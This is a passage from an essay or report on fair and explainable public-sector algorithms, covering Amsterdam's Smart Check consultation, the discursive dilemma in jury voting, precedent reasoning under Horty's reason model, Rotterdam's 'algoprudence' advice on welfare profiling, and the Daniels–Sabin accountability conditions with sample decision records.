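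Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. It learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. This makes it harder to argue that the city overruled the recipients on behalf of the voters.

Technical work can also discard some of what participants said. In one of Mushkani's cases, community groups took part from the beginning and proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria. Participants then compared thousands of images in pairs, and the developers used majority votes to turn these comparisons into preferences for training a model. Many answers were neutral. These may have meant that a place was welcoming in one way and unsafe in another, but a training method that requires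 a winner from each pair cannot record that.

Consulting people early limits what they can judge. The Brussels jury met before anyone had built anything and could offer only general principles. The Participation Council rejected Smart Check about two months before the city had results from its first model. At that stage, a panel can reasonably judge whether the aim is acceptable, but it cannot know whether the model is biased. An office should therefore consult the same people at least twice, first about whether to build the system at all, and then, once test results exist and before a pilot affects anyone, about whether those results are good enough.

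It should also say in advance what effect a "no" vote will have. A binding vote would give 18 unelected people power over a public service, and at a bank it would leave the directors legally responsible for a choice they had not made. If the vote is only advisory, the office can ignore any result it finds inconvenient. A compromise is to let officials depart from the panel's decision only if they publish their reasons and an elected body approves. In Amsterdam, this rule would have brought the Participation Council's objection before the city council a year earlier.

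The city has since reorganised its advisory bodies. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) abolished the Participation Council. The proposal to do so dates from December 2023, shortly after Smart Check ended, though the timing alone does not show a connection. Under a Gemeente Amsterdam ordinance (2025), a new advisory council can also give unrequested advice, so it can raise questions that officials leave out, but its advice is not binding. The council has at most twelve seats, and recipients or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six of them, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

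### When majorities contradict each other

A panel with the right members and a fair question still needs a voting rule, and the rule can determine the outcome. In the English juries' criminal justice case, System A got the most votes but no majority, with 15 votes to 13 for System B and 8 for System C. System B lies between the other two, so suppose it was the second choice of everyone who voted for A or C. In direct contests, B would then beat A by 21 votes to 15 and C by 28 to 8. The jurors did not rank the systems, so their second choices are unknown. An organisation with more than two options should ask for rankings.

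A harder problem arises when jurors vote on their reasons as well. Suppose three jurors advise an employer on whether to use an explainable system for shortlisting applicants. They agree that the employer should use it only if an explanation is essential here and the explainable system is accurate enough, and that it should use the more accurate, opaque system otherwise. They vote as follows:

| | Explanation is essential here | Explainable system is accurate enough | Use the explainable system |
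|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each juror is consistent, but the jury accepts each premise by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and settles each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

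The employer therefore has to choose which votes count. If it counts votes on the premises, it will use the explainable system and can give applicants two reasons that a majority of the jury supports, but two of the three jurors will think the decision is wrong. If it counts votes on the conclusion, it will use the opaque system, as most jurors want, but it cannot give a reason that most of them accept. An applicant who asks why she gets no explanation would learn that most jurors considered an explanation essential and that most considered the explainable system accurate enough.

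Voting on premises also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Juror 2 believes that an explanation is essential but wants the opaque system. Juror 2 could vote "no" on the first premise, defeating it by two votes to one, and get the preferred result. If the jurors voted on the conclusion instead, Juror 2 could vote honestly.

Neither method is always more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose that each premise is either true or false and that each juror judges each one correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the employer should use the explainable system, and voting on the premises gives that result about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, the employer should use the opaque system, and voting on the conclusion does better, with 89 per cent against 83.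 If both are false, voting on the conclusion also does slightly better, with 98 per cent against 95. If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, each method is right about 81 per cent of the time. The employer should therefore consider which mistake would be worse. The premise "explanation is essential" is also largely a judgement about values, so there may be no right answer to find.

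The employer can ask for both sets of votes and treat a contradiction as a reason to continue the discussion. Juror 2's only objection is that the explainable system is not accurate enough, which a test on past applications could help to settle. If the test convinced Juror 2 that the system is accurate enough, the jury would favour it by two votes to one. If the test convinced the other jurors that it is not, the jury would reject both that premise and the conclusion. Either way, the contradiction would disappear. The test would not answer Juror 3's objection, which is about the value of an explanation. The employer should still decide before the first vote which set will count if the contradiction remains, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours their side.

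Recording the jurors' votes on the premises is worthwhile even when their vote on the conclusion decides the case. The jury disbands after a week, but the employer will have to choose other systems for other jobs. If the employer knows that the jurors considered an explanation essential because applicants could use it to improve, it can ask whether the next group of applicants could do the same. It could not do this if it knew only that the jurors had voted two to one for a system.

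## Deciding by precedent

A precedent is a past decision that, together with its reasons, guides or binds later ones. An employer that applies a jury's reasons to later systems treats the jury's decision as a precedent. Courts in England and the United States have relied on precedents for centuries. A bank or benefits office also faces similar choices repeatedly, and could consult its earlier decisions instead of weighing fairness against explainability from scratch each time.

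This saves work and treats people more consistently. If the bank insisted last year on explaining every refused credit card and this year adopts an opaque model for car loans, someone refused a car loan can reasonably ask why the two are treated differently. The bank may have a good reason, but without the earlier decision nobody would have made it look for one.

### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on a theory

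People who disagree about values often agree about what to do in a particular case. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw this in the 1970s while working on a US national commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. Its eleven members came from different professions and held different religious views. They largely agreed about which experiments were acceptable, and disagreed mainly when they tried to explain why.

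*The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin, 1988) defends casuistry, a method that starts with cases nearly everyone judges alike and moves by comparison to less obvious ones. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, who analysed the circumstances of a case instead of strictly applying a theory. A benefits office might start with two clear cases. Almost everyone would call it wrong for a family to lose its income because of a score nobody can explain, while few people would mind if an opaque model sorted the office's mail. An unexplained home visit seems closer to the lost income than to the sorted mail.

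Suppose three officials agree that the office must explain its home visits. One thinks people deserve an explanation as a matter of respect, another expects explanations to expose mistakes, and the third wants to avoid losing in court. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. The officials can make a decision today without settling what explanations are for, but their agreement may not survive new evidence. If a test showed that explanations exposed hardly any mistakes, the second official would lose their reason for supporting them.

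Casuistry also has a bad reputation. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists for finding comparisons to excuse almost anything, and Feng and colleagues note that modern scholars have rejected the method as open to manipulation. Common-law courts limit this danger because judges publish their reasons and later judges have to respect them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the view that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Precedent would have no effect if it bound only judges who already agreed with it.

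### From the facts to a recorded reason

Suppose the benefits office has to choose a model that selects tenants for bank statement checks. Before looking up earlier decisions, the office should write down the facts that matter, such as what happens to the people selected, how accurate each model is, and whether people can correct a mistake. Otherwise, staff who already know which result they want can describe the new case so that it resembles a convenient old one.

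The office then retrieves similar cases, including any with a different outcome. It compares them with the new case, listing the facts they share and those that appear in only one. If the differences do not matter, it follows the earlier decision. If one does, the office can decline to follow the earlier decision because of that difference, which is called distinguishing the case.

Finally, the office records what it decided and why. It needs to identify which facts determined the decision, because the next official can't tell that from a list of all the facts. The philosopher John Horty has worked out precisely how much depends on this.

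### The reason model

In Horty's 2011 reason model, a case consists of factors that favour one side or the other. Whoever decides the case states a reason, made up of one or more factors favouring the winning side. The decision ranks this reason above all the opposing factors in the case taken together. Later decisions may add rankings but must not contradict existing ones.

Suppose the benefits office once had to choose a model for selecting welfare applicants for home visits. An opaque model was more accurate and cheaper. The office chose an explainable one and gave as its reason that the visits were intrusive. Two new cases then arrive:

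| Case | Factors for the explainable model | Factors for the opaque model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case: home visits to welfare applicants | Check is intrusive; people can correct mistakes | More accurate; cheaper | Explainable model, because the check is intrusive |
| Checks of tenants' bank statements | Check is intrusive | More accurate | Office must choose the explainable model |
| Visits to find dangerous gas boilers | Check is intrusive | More accurate; errors threaten lives | Office may choose either |

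When the office decided about home visits, it ranked "intrusive" above "more accurate and cheaper", and therefore also above "more accurate" alone. Choosing the opaque model for the bank statements would contradict that ranking, because it would put "more accurate" above "intrusive". It makes no difference that tenants cannot correct mistakes, because the office did not rely on that factor in the earlier decision.

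For gas boilers, the office can choose the opaque model because it is more accurate and errors threaten lives, a reason the past decision did not weigh against intrusiveness. It could not give greater accuracy as its only reason, since it has already ranked that below intrusiveness. It could also choose the explainable model, but it would then be ranking intrusiveness above a threat to life as well, and would have to follow that ranking in later cases. Both choices are consistent with the past decision, and the reason model does not determine which is better.

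A precedent binds a new case if every factor in its stated reason is present again and the new case has no opposing factors beyond those the reason already outweighed. Formally, let R be the set of factors in the past case's stated reason and D the set of factors on its losing side. In the new case, let P′ be the factors for the side that won before and D′ the factors against it. The precedent binds if R is contained in P′ and D′ is contained in D.

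This makes distinguishing a precedent harder than it sounds. The office cannot avoid following the precedent by pointing out that the tenants live in another district, or that the bank-statement checks are even more intrusive than the visits. It must either identify a new factor that favours the opaque model or show that part of the old reason is missing from the new case.

The wording of the reason therefore determines which later cases a precedent settles. If the office had chosen the explainable model for home visits "because the check is intrusive and people can correct mistakes", the bank-statement case would be open, since tenants cannot correct mistakes. The case would also be open if the office had recorded no reason, because a later official could safely infer only that all the factors on the winning side together outweighed those on the losing side. A broad reason settles more cases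 in advance, but these include cases the office has not thought about.

Unlike Alexy's weight formula, this model needs no number for how bad an intrusive check is. But the simple version treats every factor as either present or absent, so a 1-point gain in accuracy counts the same as a 10-point gain. Horty has since extended the model to factors that come in degrees. In the extended version, if the office once refused to give up explanations for a 3-point gain, it should also refuse for a 2-point gain, but that decision doesn't settle what it should do for a 10-point gain.

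When precedents don't settle a case, the office still has to weigh the values. Caputo describes the same situation in court, where past cases may support several rules equally well and the judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. With precedents, fewer choices need this kind of judgement, and each new decision reduces the number a little further.

### The Rotterdam advice

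The best-documented attempt to create such precedents for public algorithms comes from the Netherlands. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam chose which welfare recipients to re-examine using a model that looked for patterns in more than 60 characteristics. After the city abandoned the model, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit asked an independent commission what other cities should learn from the case.

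Algorithm Audit calls the results of such work "algoprudence", a play on "jurisprudence". Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, define it as decentralised, case-based judgement about the responsible use of algorithms. All three hold positions at Algorithm Audit. They argue that courts cannot supply the missing norms quickly, because few suitable cases reach them and judges answer only the questions needed to decide whether a decision was lawful. Unlike case law, algoprudence binds nobody and has no hierarchy of courts. Meuwese and colleagues also distinguish it from "best practices", because a commission has to argue about what is right, not merely what works.

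*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the commission's advice. Rotterdam had not commissioned this advice. The commission's five members were a researcher at Rotterdam's ombudsman, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, an alderman from Tilburg and two academics who work on technology and governance. They met once, on 30 June 2023, and approved the text two months later. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Algoprudence* (2023), Algorithm Audit presented the advice to the Dutch digitalisation minister on 29 November.

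The commission's main question was which characteristics a city may use to select welfare recipients for re-examination. It judged 17 of them, and considered six usable and eleven not. These are some of its verdicts, with the reasoning in the advice:

| Characteristic | Verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Usable | Has a reasonable connection with the purpose of the check |
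| Age | Usable | Cities already exempt people above pension age |
| Low literacy; postcode | Not usable | Can stand in for a person's origin |
| ADHD; visits to a psychologist | Not usable | The law may forbid using data on mental health |
| Assertiveness; professional appearance | Not usable | Depends on an official's subjective impression |
| Sector of work experience | Not usable | The job market changes, so old data mislead |

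The other usable characteristics were reminders to supply information, participation in a work programme, household type, and whether a rule on sharing living costs applied. The commission also rejected gender, number of children, the reason for an appointment, and the means of contact.

The commission concluded that cities could use algorithmic profiling responsibly for re-examinations, but that Rotterdam's method did not qualify. The city had used xgboost, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. To explain a selection honestly, the city would have to tell a resident how many trees had selected them because of their age and how many because of their household. The commission considered this too complex and thought it left residents practically unable to object. It wanted explanations such as "your age is between A and B and you live in household type C", and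 suggested simpler methods such as logistic regression.

The commission also wanted cities to use several selection methods together, in particular continuous random samples. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 recipients, and 10 per cent in each have an error in their file. The city checks 200 people in the north and 50 in the south, and finds 20 errors and 5. If it allocates next year's checks by the number of errors it found, four fifths of the checks will again go to the north, although both districts have the same error rate. Random samples of 100 people from each district would contain about ten errors each, and the city could see that its profile was misleading.

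The purpose of a re-examination affected how strict the commission was. It would allow a city to use more characteristics if the city treated re-examination as a service and helped people correct their files. The city could then use low literacy, for example, to identify people who struggle with the forms. If the city treats re-examination as a control, using the same characteristic exposes a disadvantaged group to a stressful investigation. The commission based its 17 verdicts on the assumption that control was the more realistic description.

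The advice shows a strength and a weakness of agreeing on cases. Five people with different jobs reached a joint verdict on 17 characteristics, even though, according to the document, individual statements do not necessarily reflect each member's view. But some verdicts are broader than the reasons given for them. Exempting pensioners justifies using age to leave people out, but it does little to justify giving younger people higher scores. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's model gave higher risk scores to young people and people with roommates. A city that copied "age is usable" from the commission's list without reading the reasoning could easily end up with a rule that penalises the young, like DUO's.

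### Applying the advice in another city

Meuwese and colleagues argue that the Rotterdam judgement also applies to similar cases, including Amsterdam's Smart Check. Both cities used machine learning to decide which welfare cases to examine. But Rotterdam re-examined people who already received welfare, while Amsterdam screened new applications and used a type of model that is easier to understand.

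Whether the verdict on xgboost covers Smart Check depends on how one reads the commission's reason. If the reason was that residents could not learn which characteristics had led to their selection, Amsterdam could distinguish Smart Check, because its model recorded how much each characteristic added to the score. If the reason was that residents could not follow the statistical methods that produced the scores, Smart Check had the same fault. Meuwese and colleagues lean towards this stricter reading and doubt that Smart Check was really explainable. That reading seems too strict, because it would also exclude logistic regression, which the commission recommended even though it too derives its weights from data by a procedure few residents could follow.

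The verdicts on characteristics are easier to apply to other cases. Amsterdam had already left out gender and postcodes, as the commission later recommended. It also left out age, which is consistent with the advice because "usable" means a city may use age but doesn't have to.

Algorithm Audit has also published advice on other cases. In European AI Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit*, Algorithm Audit's board members describe advice against using SIM card type or postcode in risk profiles, because both can stand in for ethnicity. Another commission examined a model that labels disinformation on Twitter and believed it contained no indirect bias of a more complex kind. The board members hope others will learn from, challenge and reuse these decisions.

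There is little evidence that anyone has reused the Rotterdam advice. Meuwese and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that other municipalities were already doing so, but they knew this only "anecdotally" and named none. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) offers an indirect check, based on a survey of Dutch public agencies about automated risk selection and group interviews with eleven of them. A few agencies added randomly chosen people to their lists, as the commission had recommended, but they did so to keep the selection from influencing the staff who carry out the checks. The commission's purpose was to detect bias in the profile, so the agencies may well have had the idea independently.

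On other points, practice differed from the advice. The commission had told cities to name the selection criteria when informing people of their selection, but the agencies' decisions did not mention that risk selection had played a part. Most agencies had no procedure for checking whether their selection rules discriminated. These findings do not prove that the advice failed, because only 36 of the 86 organisations completed the survey and the commission had addressed its advice to municipalities. Drouen and colleagues also found that agencies wanted to learn from one another, which suggests there would be demand for a collection of cases if agencies knew about it.

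### Precedents for AI systems

Researchers have also tested whether precedents can guide people or language models in making large numbers of decisions. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines.

In their method, software first retrieves past cases whose descriptions are close in meaning to that of the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as "precedent" or "doesn't apply". Finally, the software derives the new decision from the verdicts in the precedents. The participants were 35 members of three communities on the discussion site Reddit and 60 people from two demographic groups. The Reddit members decided whether to keep or remove comments, and the others rated how toxic social media posts were.

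In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's standard significantly more often than decisions based on guidelines. In these groups, the match rate rose by 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents, and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. For most of the tasks, retrieving more past cases also increased accuracy.

Chen and Zhang also asked participants to make their own final decision after reviewing the precedents, which they were free not to follow. These free decisions were not significantly better than those based on guidelines in any group. The improvement appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the result. People apparently recognised which cases were similar but did not always follow them.

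These effects are large, but the studies measured agreement with what a group already thinks. That is a sensible test for a Reddit community's own rules. A benefits office, though, may have treated people unfairly for years, and a method that accurately reproduces its past decisions would continue the unfairness. Participants also marked only whether a case applied, not why. Chen and Zhang left out the reasons because writing a full argument for each case takes a lot of work. By Horty's standard such precedents are rather weak, since nobody knows which facts determined the decision.

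Feng and colleagues addressed an earlier stage, building the collection of cases. In *Case Repositories*, they consider how an AI system should respond to requests for legal advice. They gathered 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts identified the facts that would change their view of a good answer. They then used a language model to produce variations on the questions, and planned for members of the public to rate possible answers and improve the cases.

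One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who collects and sells users' data. The experts asked, among other things, whether advertisers collected data too, so the language model wrote three versions, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company. Feng and colleagues describe the process but do not report whether an AI system performs better with such a repository.

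The technique could help the benefits office even without an AI system. The office could take its decision on home visits and change one fact at a time, asking what it would do if the opaque model were twice as accurate, or if a phone call replaced the visit. The changes that lead officials to a different decision show which facts matter to them. Feng and colleagues warn that cases on which people have no firm view make poor precedents, so the office should discard variations that nobody feels strongly about.

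Caputo's essay, written mostly in 2024 and published in 2026, provides a theory for this work. It compares AI models to judges. Both decide new cases by finding patterns in old ones, and both need further guidance when those patterns support several answers. In law, that guidance comes from principles and analogies, and Caputo suggests that AI developers could learn from the long debate about how these fit together. The essay argues by analogy and does not test a system. Caputo discloses having since started to work with the researchers behind both case-based projects.

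For operational decisions, the comparison is limited because judges state reasons that later judges must not contradict, while a model's training examples usually contain only the results. A model trained on 10,000 of the bank's old loan decisions may imitate them well, but neither the bank nor an applicant can point to the reason that a new decision has to respect. If the bank wants precedents that constrain later decisions in this way, people have to write the reasons down.

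### When an early decision was wrong

Following precedents can entrench a mistake. Suppose ten cities each have to decide whether to use a certain characteristic, and each has a 70 per cent chance of deciding correctly on its own. If they decide independently, about seven will be right. If nine copy the first, there is a 70 per cent chance that all ten are right and a 30 per cent chance that all are wrong. The average is the same, but if all ten are wrong, no city will have better results that could reveal the mistake.

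The Rotterdam commission's conditional approval of profiling could turn out to be such a mistake. In June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in its tasks and services (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026). It was concerned that filtering people by postcode, education, income or other characteristics could easily lead to unlawful distinctions. Amnesty International, whose report covers nine countries, wants governments to ban risk profiling altogether. It also wants agencies to stop now, before any ban takes effect (Van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

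Defenders of precedent can answer that courts overrule earlier decisions too, as the US Supreme Court did in 2022 when it withdrew the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in 1973. But the court's later judgment replaces the earlier one, and algoprudence has no highest court whose judgments do this. A city that consults it today finds a conditional yes from five people in 2023 and a no from a state commission in 2026, with no rule for deciding which should prevail. The city can at least compare their reasons. If the state commission objects that profiling discriminates in ways nobody notices, the city can ask whether random samples would reveal this, as the Rotterdam commission hoped.

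Recording narrow reasons also limits the damage a precedent can do. If the Rotterdam commission had written "age is usable to exempt people above pension age", a city could not have used the decision to justify higher scores for the young. When a decision rests on little evidence, a narrow reason seems wiser, even though it settles fewer future cases.

### Who decides what counts as similar

Another objection is that comparing cases reopens the dispute about values. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, and people's values affect which respects they think matter. Somebody who cares mainly about privacy will see home visits and boiler inspections as similar, because a stranger enters the home in both, while somebody who cares mainly about safety will see them as quite different. The reason model does not help with this, because people have to choose the factors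 before they can apply it.

Software that finds similar cases has the same problem. Chen and Zhang use the similarity of two descriptions as a proxy for relevance. Such a method would probably place "a home visit to check for fraud" near "a home visit to check for gas leaks", because the words are almost the same. It might place a demand for bank statements further from the fraud visit, although both intrude on private life to check for fraud.

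Deciding by precedent at least narrows the dispute. Officials have to say whether a particular difference between cases should change the result, rather than whether fairness matters more than explainability, which they could argue about for years. They can also test their answer on other cases. Someone who claims that a threat to life justifies an opaque model for boiler inspections has to accept opaque models in other life-threatening cases too, or explain how those cases differ.

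The Rotterdam commission's distinction between service and control shows how important it is to describe a factor well. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, uses an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit. It offers them a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. This looks like a service, but Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit found a serious problem in 2025, because colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes of their conversations with parents.

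An official who considered only the algorithm's purpose would classify it as a service and apply the commission's milder standard. It is better to ask whether the information could be used against the parents, because that question concerns what can happen to them rather than what the agency intends. An official who asked it would classify the algorithm, at least partly, as a control. The commission similarly warned that a service-minded approach must be more than a different way of presenting the same check.

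### Cases that make poor guides

Documented cases are seldom typical. Algorithm Audit chose Rotterdam partly because its model was controversial and partly because an unusual amount of information about the model was public. Lighthouse Reports had asked dozens of cities for access to their systems, and only Rotterdam provided the model, the code and the training data. Rotterdam became the example for other cities because it was open, and there is no precedent from the cities that refused.

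A collection of scandals can overstate how often AI systems cause harm. Suppose 100 cities each use a risk model, and ten of the models become public because something goes wrong. Eight of those ten turn out to be harmful, compared with five of the other 90. A reader of the published cases would conclude that 80 per cent of such models are harmful, when the true figure is 13 per cent. Published cases can also understate harm, if organisations publish only the systems they are proud of.

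The selection of published cases distorts the reason model less than it distorts a simple count of past results. Under Horty's rule, one well-reasoned decision binds as firmly as fifty, so it does not matter whether most published cases ended in a refusal. But the selection still affects which factors appear at all. Rotterdam's training data did not represent young people properly, and such an obvious defect makes the case less useful for learning how to judge a model built on good data. A collection of scandals may contain many easy refusals but few difficult choices between two competent systems, which are the cases the bank needs.

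Organisations can correct some of this by recording ordinary decisions as well as controversial ones. The benefits office could pick one in twenty decisions about its systems at random and write it up in the same detail. Variations like those Feng and colleagues produce can fill the remaining gaps, although people may judge an invented case less carefully than a real one that affects somebody's income.

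### Advice that nobody has to follow

Algorithm Audit acknowledges that it has no mandate to issue binding decisions. Chen and Zhang's results suggest that this is a serious weakness, since their participants benefited from precedents only when they decided the outcome. Those participants were moderating comments, a much simpler task than choosing a risk model, but officials with budgets and deadlines have stronger motives than they did to set an inconvenient case aside.

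General guidance has the same problem, however. The Dutch government's framework collects the rules and recommendations for public algorithms, but Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that it is often unknown and too complex. In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a practical guideline for profiling algorithms, which TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes as helping public organisations judge whether an algorithm is fair. The guideline may reach more officials than a single case would. But Meuwese and colleagues argue that technical standards cannot settle choices that depend so heavily on context, and note that the standards supporting the EU AI Act are mostly written by private organisations and sold for a fee. A guideline and a set of cases can support each other, since officials can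 turn to the cases when they do not know how to apply the guideline.

An organisation can also bind itself to its earlier decisions. The bank's board could decide that staff must follow an earlier decision on a lending model unless they explain in writing how the new case differs or the board openly overrules that decision. Staff could still respond to new facts, but could not ignore the earlier decision without saying so. It would be best to start with a few decisions whose reasons the board is confident about, because a binding rule also makes early mistakes more harmful.

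Even then, somebody has to notice when the bank departs from its own precedents. Its auditors can compare files, but they may look at only a few each year. The refused car buyer has a much stronger motive to object, but she can do so only if the bank explains its refusal and shows her how it decided the earlier case.

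## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and reopening decisions

To challenge the bank, the refused car buyer needs its reasons, a way to object, and somebody who has to answer. Patients need the same things when an insurer or health service declines to pay for a treatment. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness for such cases. They argued that no health system can meet every reasonable claim, and that no shared principle is precise enough to rank the claims. But a patient can still have good reason to accept a refusal as fair if the process meets four conditions:

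- Publicity: the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people who are looking for terms that everyone can accept would regard those reasons as relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation: somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

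In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong applies these conditions to the choice of a fairness measure. A health service cannot fund every treatment, and a model usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure, so in both cases the organisation has to turn down some reasonable claims. Wong makes the publicity condition stricter. The choice is legitimate only if the organisation explains in plain language how it affects each group. The bank could meet this requirement for its scorecard by publishing that 225 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants with short credit histories do not get a loan, compared with 75 of every 1,000 other creditworthy applicants.

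### Who decides which reasons are relevant

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Wong reports the complaint that Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded" and only compare such people to footballers who accept rules that promote the game. Two fair-minded people could easily disagree about whether the bank's costs are a relevant reason to withhold an explanation. In practice the bank would decide, because it writes the reasons and chooses whom to consult. It could accept a saving of €2 million as a relevant reason and dismiss someone's wish to have a person look at their case as sentiment.

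Daniels and Sabin reply that a broad range of the people affected should be involved, so that the discussion covers everything they consider relevant. This helps only if the organisation cannot ignore them. The philosopher Gabriele Badano proposes a stricter condition, that decision-makers look for reasons every reasonable person can accept. Because some people lose out whatever is decided, decision-makers would choose the option most acceptable to those who like it least. Greater efficiency for society as a whole would not justify overriding the claims of the most vulnerable.

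Badano's condition seems to favour the bank's complex model, which lowers the highest risk that any group faces. But more people with longer histories end up without a loan because they don't get explanations that would help them correct mistakes. Each of them loses as much as a refused applicant with a short history. Which model the condition favours therefore depends on whether the bank compares the risks people face beforehand or their final outcomes, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

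Wong also warns that both versions of the condition could favour people who argue well, and suggests allowing other ways of speaking, such as personal stories. These replies improve the discussion, but the organisation still decides what counts as a reason. The bank should at least have to publish the objections it dismissed as irrelevant, so that a regulator can check whether they all came from the same group.

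### What to write down

An organisation can report its reasons reliably only if it wrote them down when it made the decision. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* suggests documenting how a trade-off meets Beauchamp and Childress's six conditions for overriding a principle. For an operational decision, the record should include the conflict, the options rejected, the evidence and its uncertainty, and the value that gets less protection. It should also include the safeguards for the people the decision disadvantages, the name of the person who decided, and the date of the next review.

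Uncertainty can change a decision, though organisations may be tempted to leave it out of their reasons. Chichet's *AI in UK Public Services* discusses a model that scores the fraud risk of applications for advances of Universal Credit, a UK benefit, before they are paid. In 2024–25 the government issued £0.8 billion in advances and estimated fraud and error at between £0 and £60 million. Losses at the upper end, 7.5 per cent of the money, could justify delaying some urgent payments, but if the true figure is zero, the delays would prevent no fraud or error.

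Here is a short record for an invented employer that receives 2,000 applications a year and invites 400 people to interviews:

| Entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use a readable points model to choose whom to interview |
| Conflict | An opaque model seems fairer to people with career breaks, but recruiters could not explain its rankings |
| Options rejected | The opaque model; recruiters reading every CV (about 170 hours a year); a lottery among the 1,000 applicants who meet the minimum requirements (would miss 60% of qualified people in both groups) |
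| Evidence | Recruiters judged 300 of last year's applicants well qualified. The points model missed 26 of the 100 with career breaks and 36 of the 200 without. The opaque model missed 20 and 36 |
| Uncertainty | Chance alone could explain the difference between 26 and 20. The recruiters may themselves have underrated people with career breaks |
| Value given less protection | Fairness to qualified people with career breaks |
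| Safeguards | A recruiter reads the 100 highest-ranked rejected CVs with a career break, and should find at least 6 of the 26 people missed. Rejected applicants can ask which factors lowered their ranking |
| Decided by | Head of recruitment, against the advice of the works council |
| Review | 1 December 2027, or earlier if a trigger applies |

To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the employer has to compare the two models person by person. Suppose the opaque model found 14 people with career breaks whom the points model missed, and missed 8 whom the points model found. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in four.

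The lottery is on the list because *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) recommends first asking whether an organisation should rank people at all. A lottery would treat both groups equally and be easy to explain. The employer rejected it for missing too many qualified people, and an applicant can check and dispute that reason.

### What public registers ask for

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Dutch Algorithm Register has an entry for Smart Check, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) provides a template for public bodies. Neither was designed as a record of a trade-off, but a member of the public who wants an organisation's reasons will often start there:

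| What the record needs | Dutch entry for Smart Check | UK template |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict | Not mentioned | No field |
| Options rejected | None | Field for alternatives considered |
| Evidence and uncertainty | Says the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process, without figures | Fields for performance and bias tests, but not specifically for uncertainty |
| Value given less protection | None; lists three advantages | No field, though risks come close |
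| Safeguards | Checks by several employees, staff training | Fields for human review, appeals and measures against risks |
| Who decided | The municipality, with a general contact address | Job title of the person accountable for the tool |
| Review date | None | Field for maintenance; advice to check the record every few months |

The Dutch entry is most misleading about what happened after the city wrote it. It still says the city will decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents, even though Amsterdam last changed the page in September 2025, two years after the system's listed end date. The entry says Smart Check is out of use, but not how the pilot went or why the city stopped it.

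Even so, the entry is better than many. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, as Smart Check's does. But she also found that filling in the form made officials think about whether a system was justified and how to manage its risks. This suggests that a record can improve a decision even if hardly anyone reads it.

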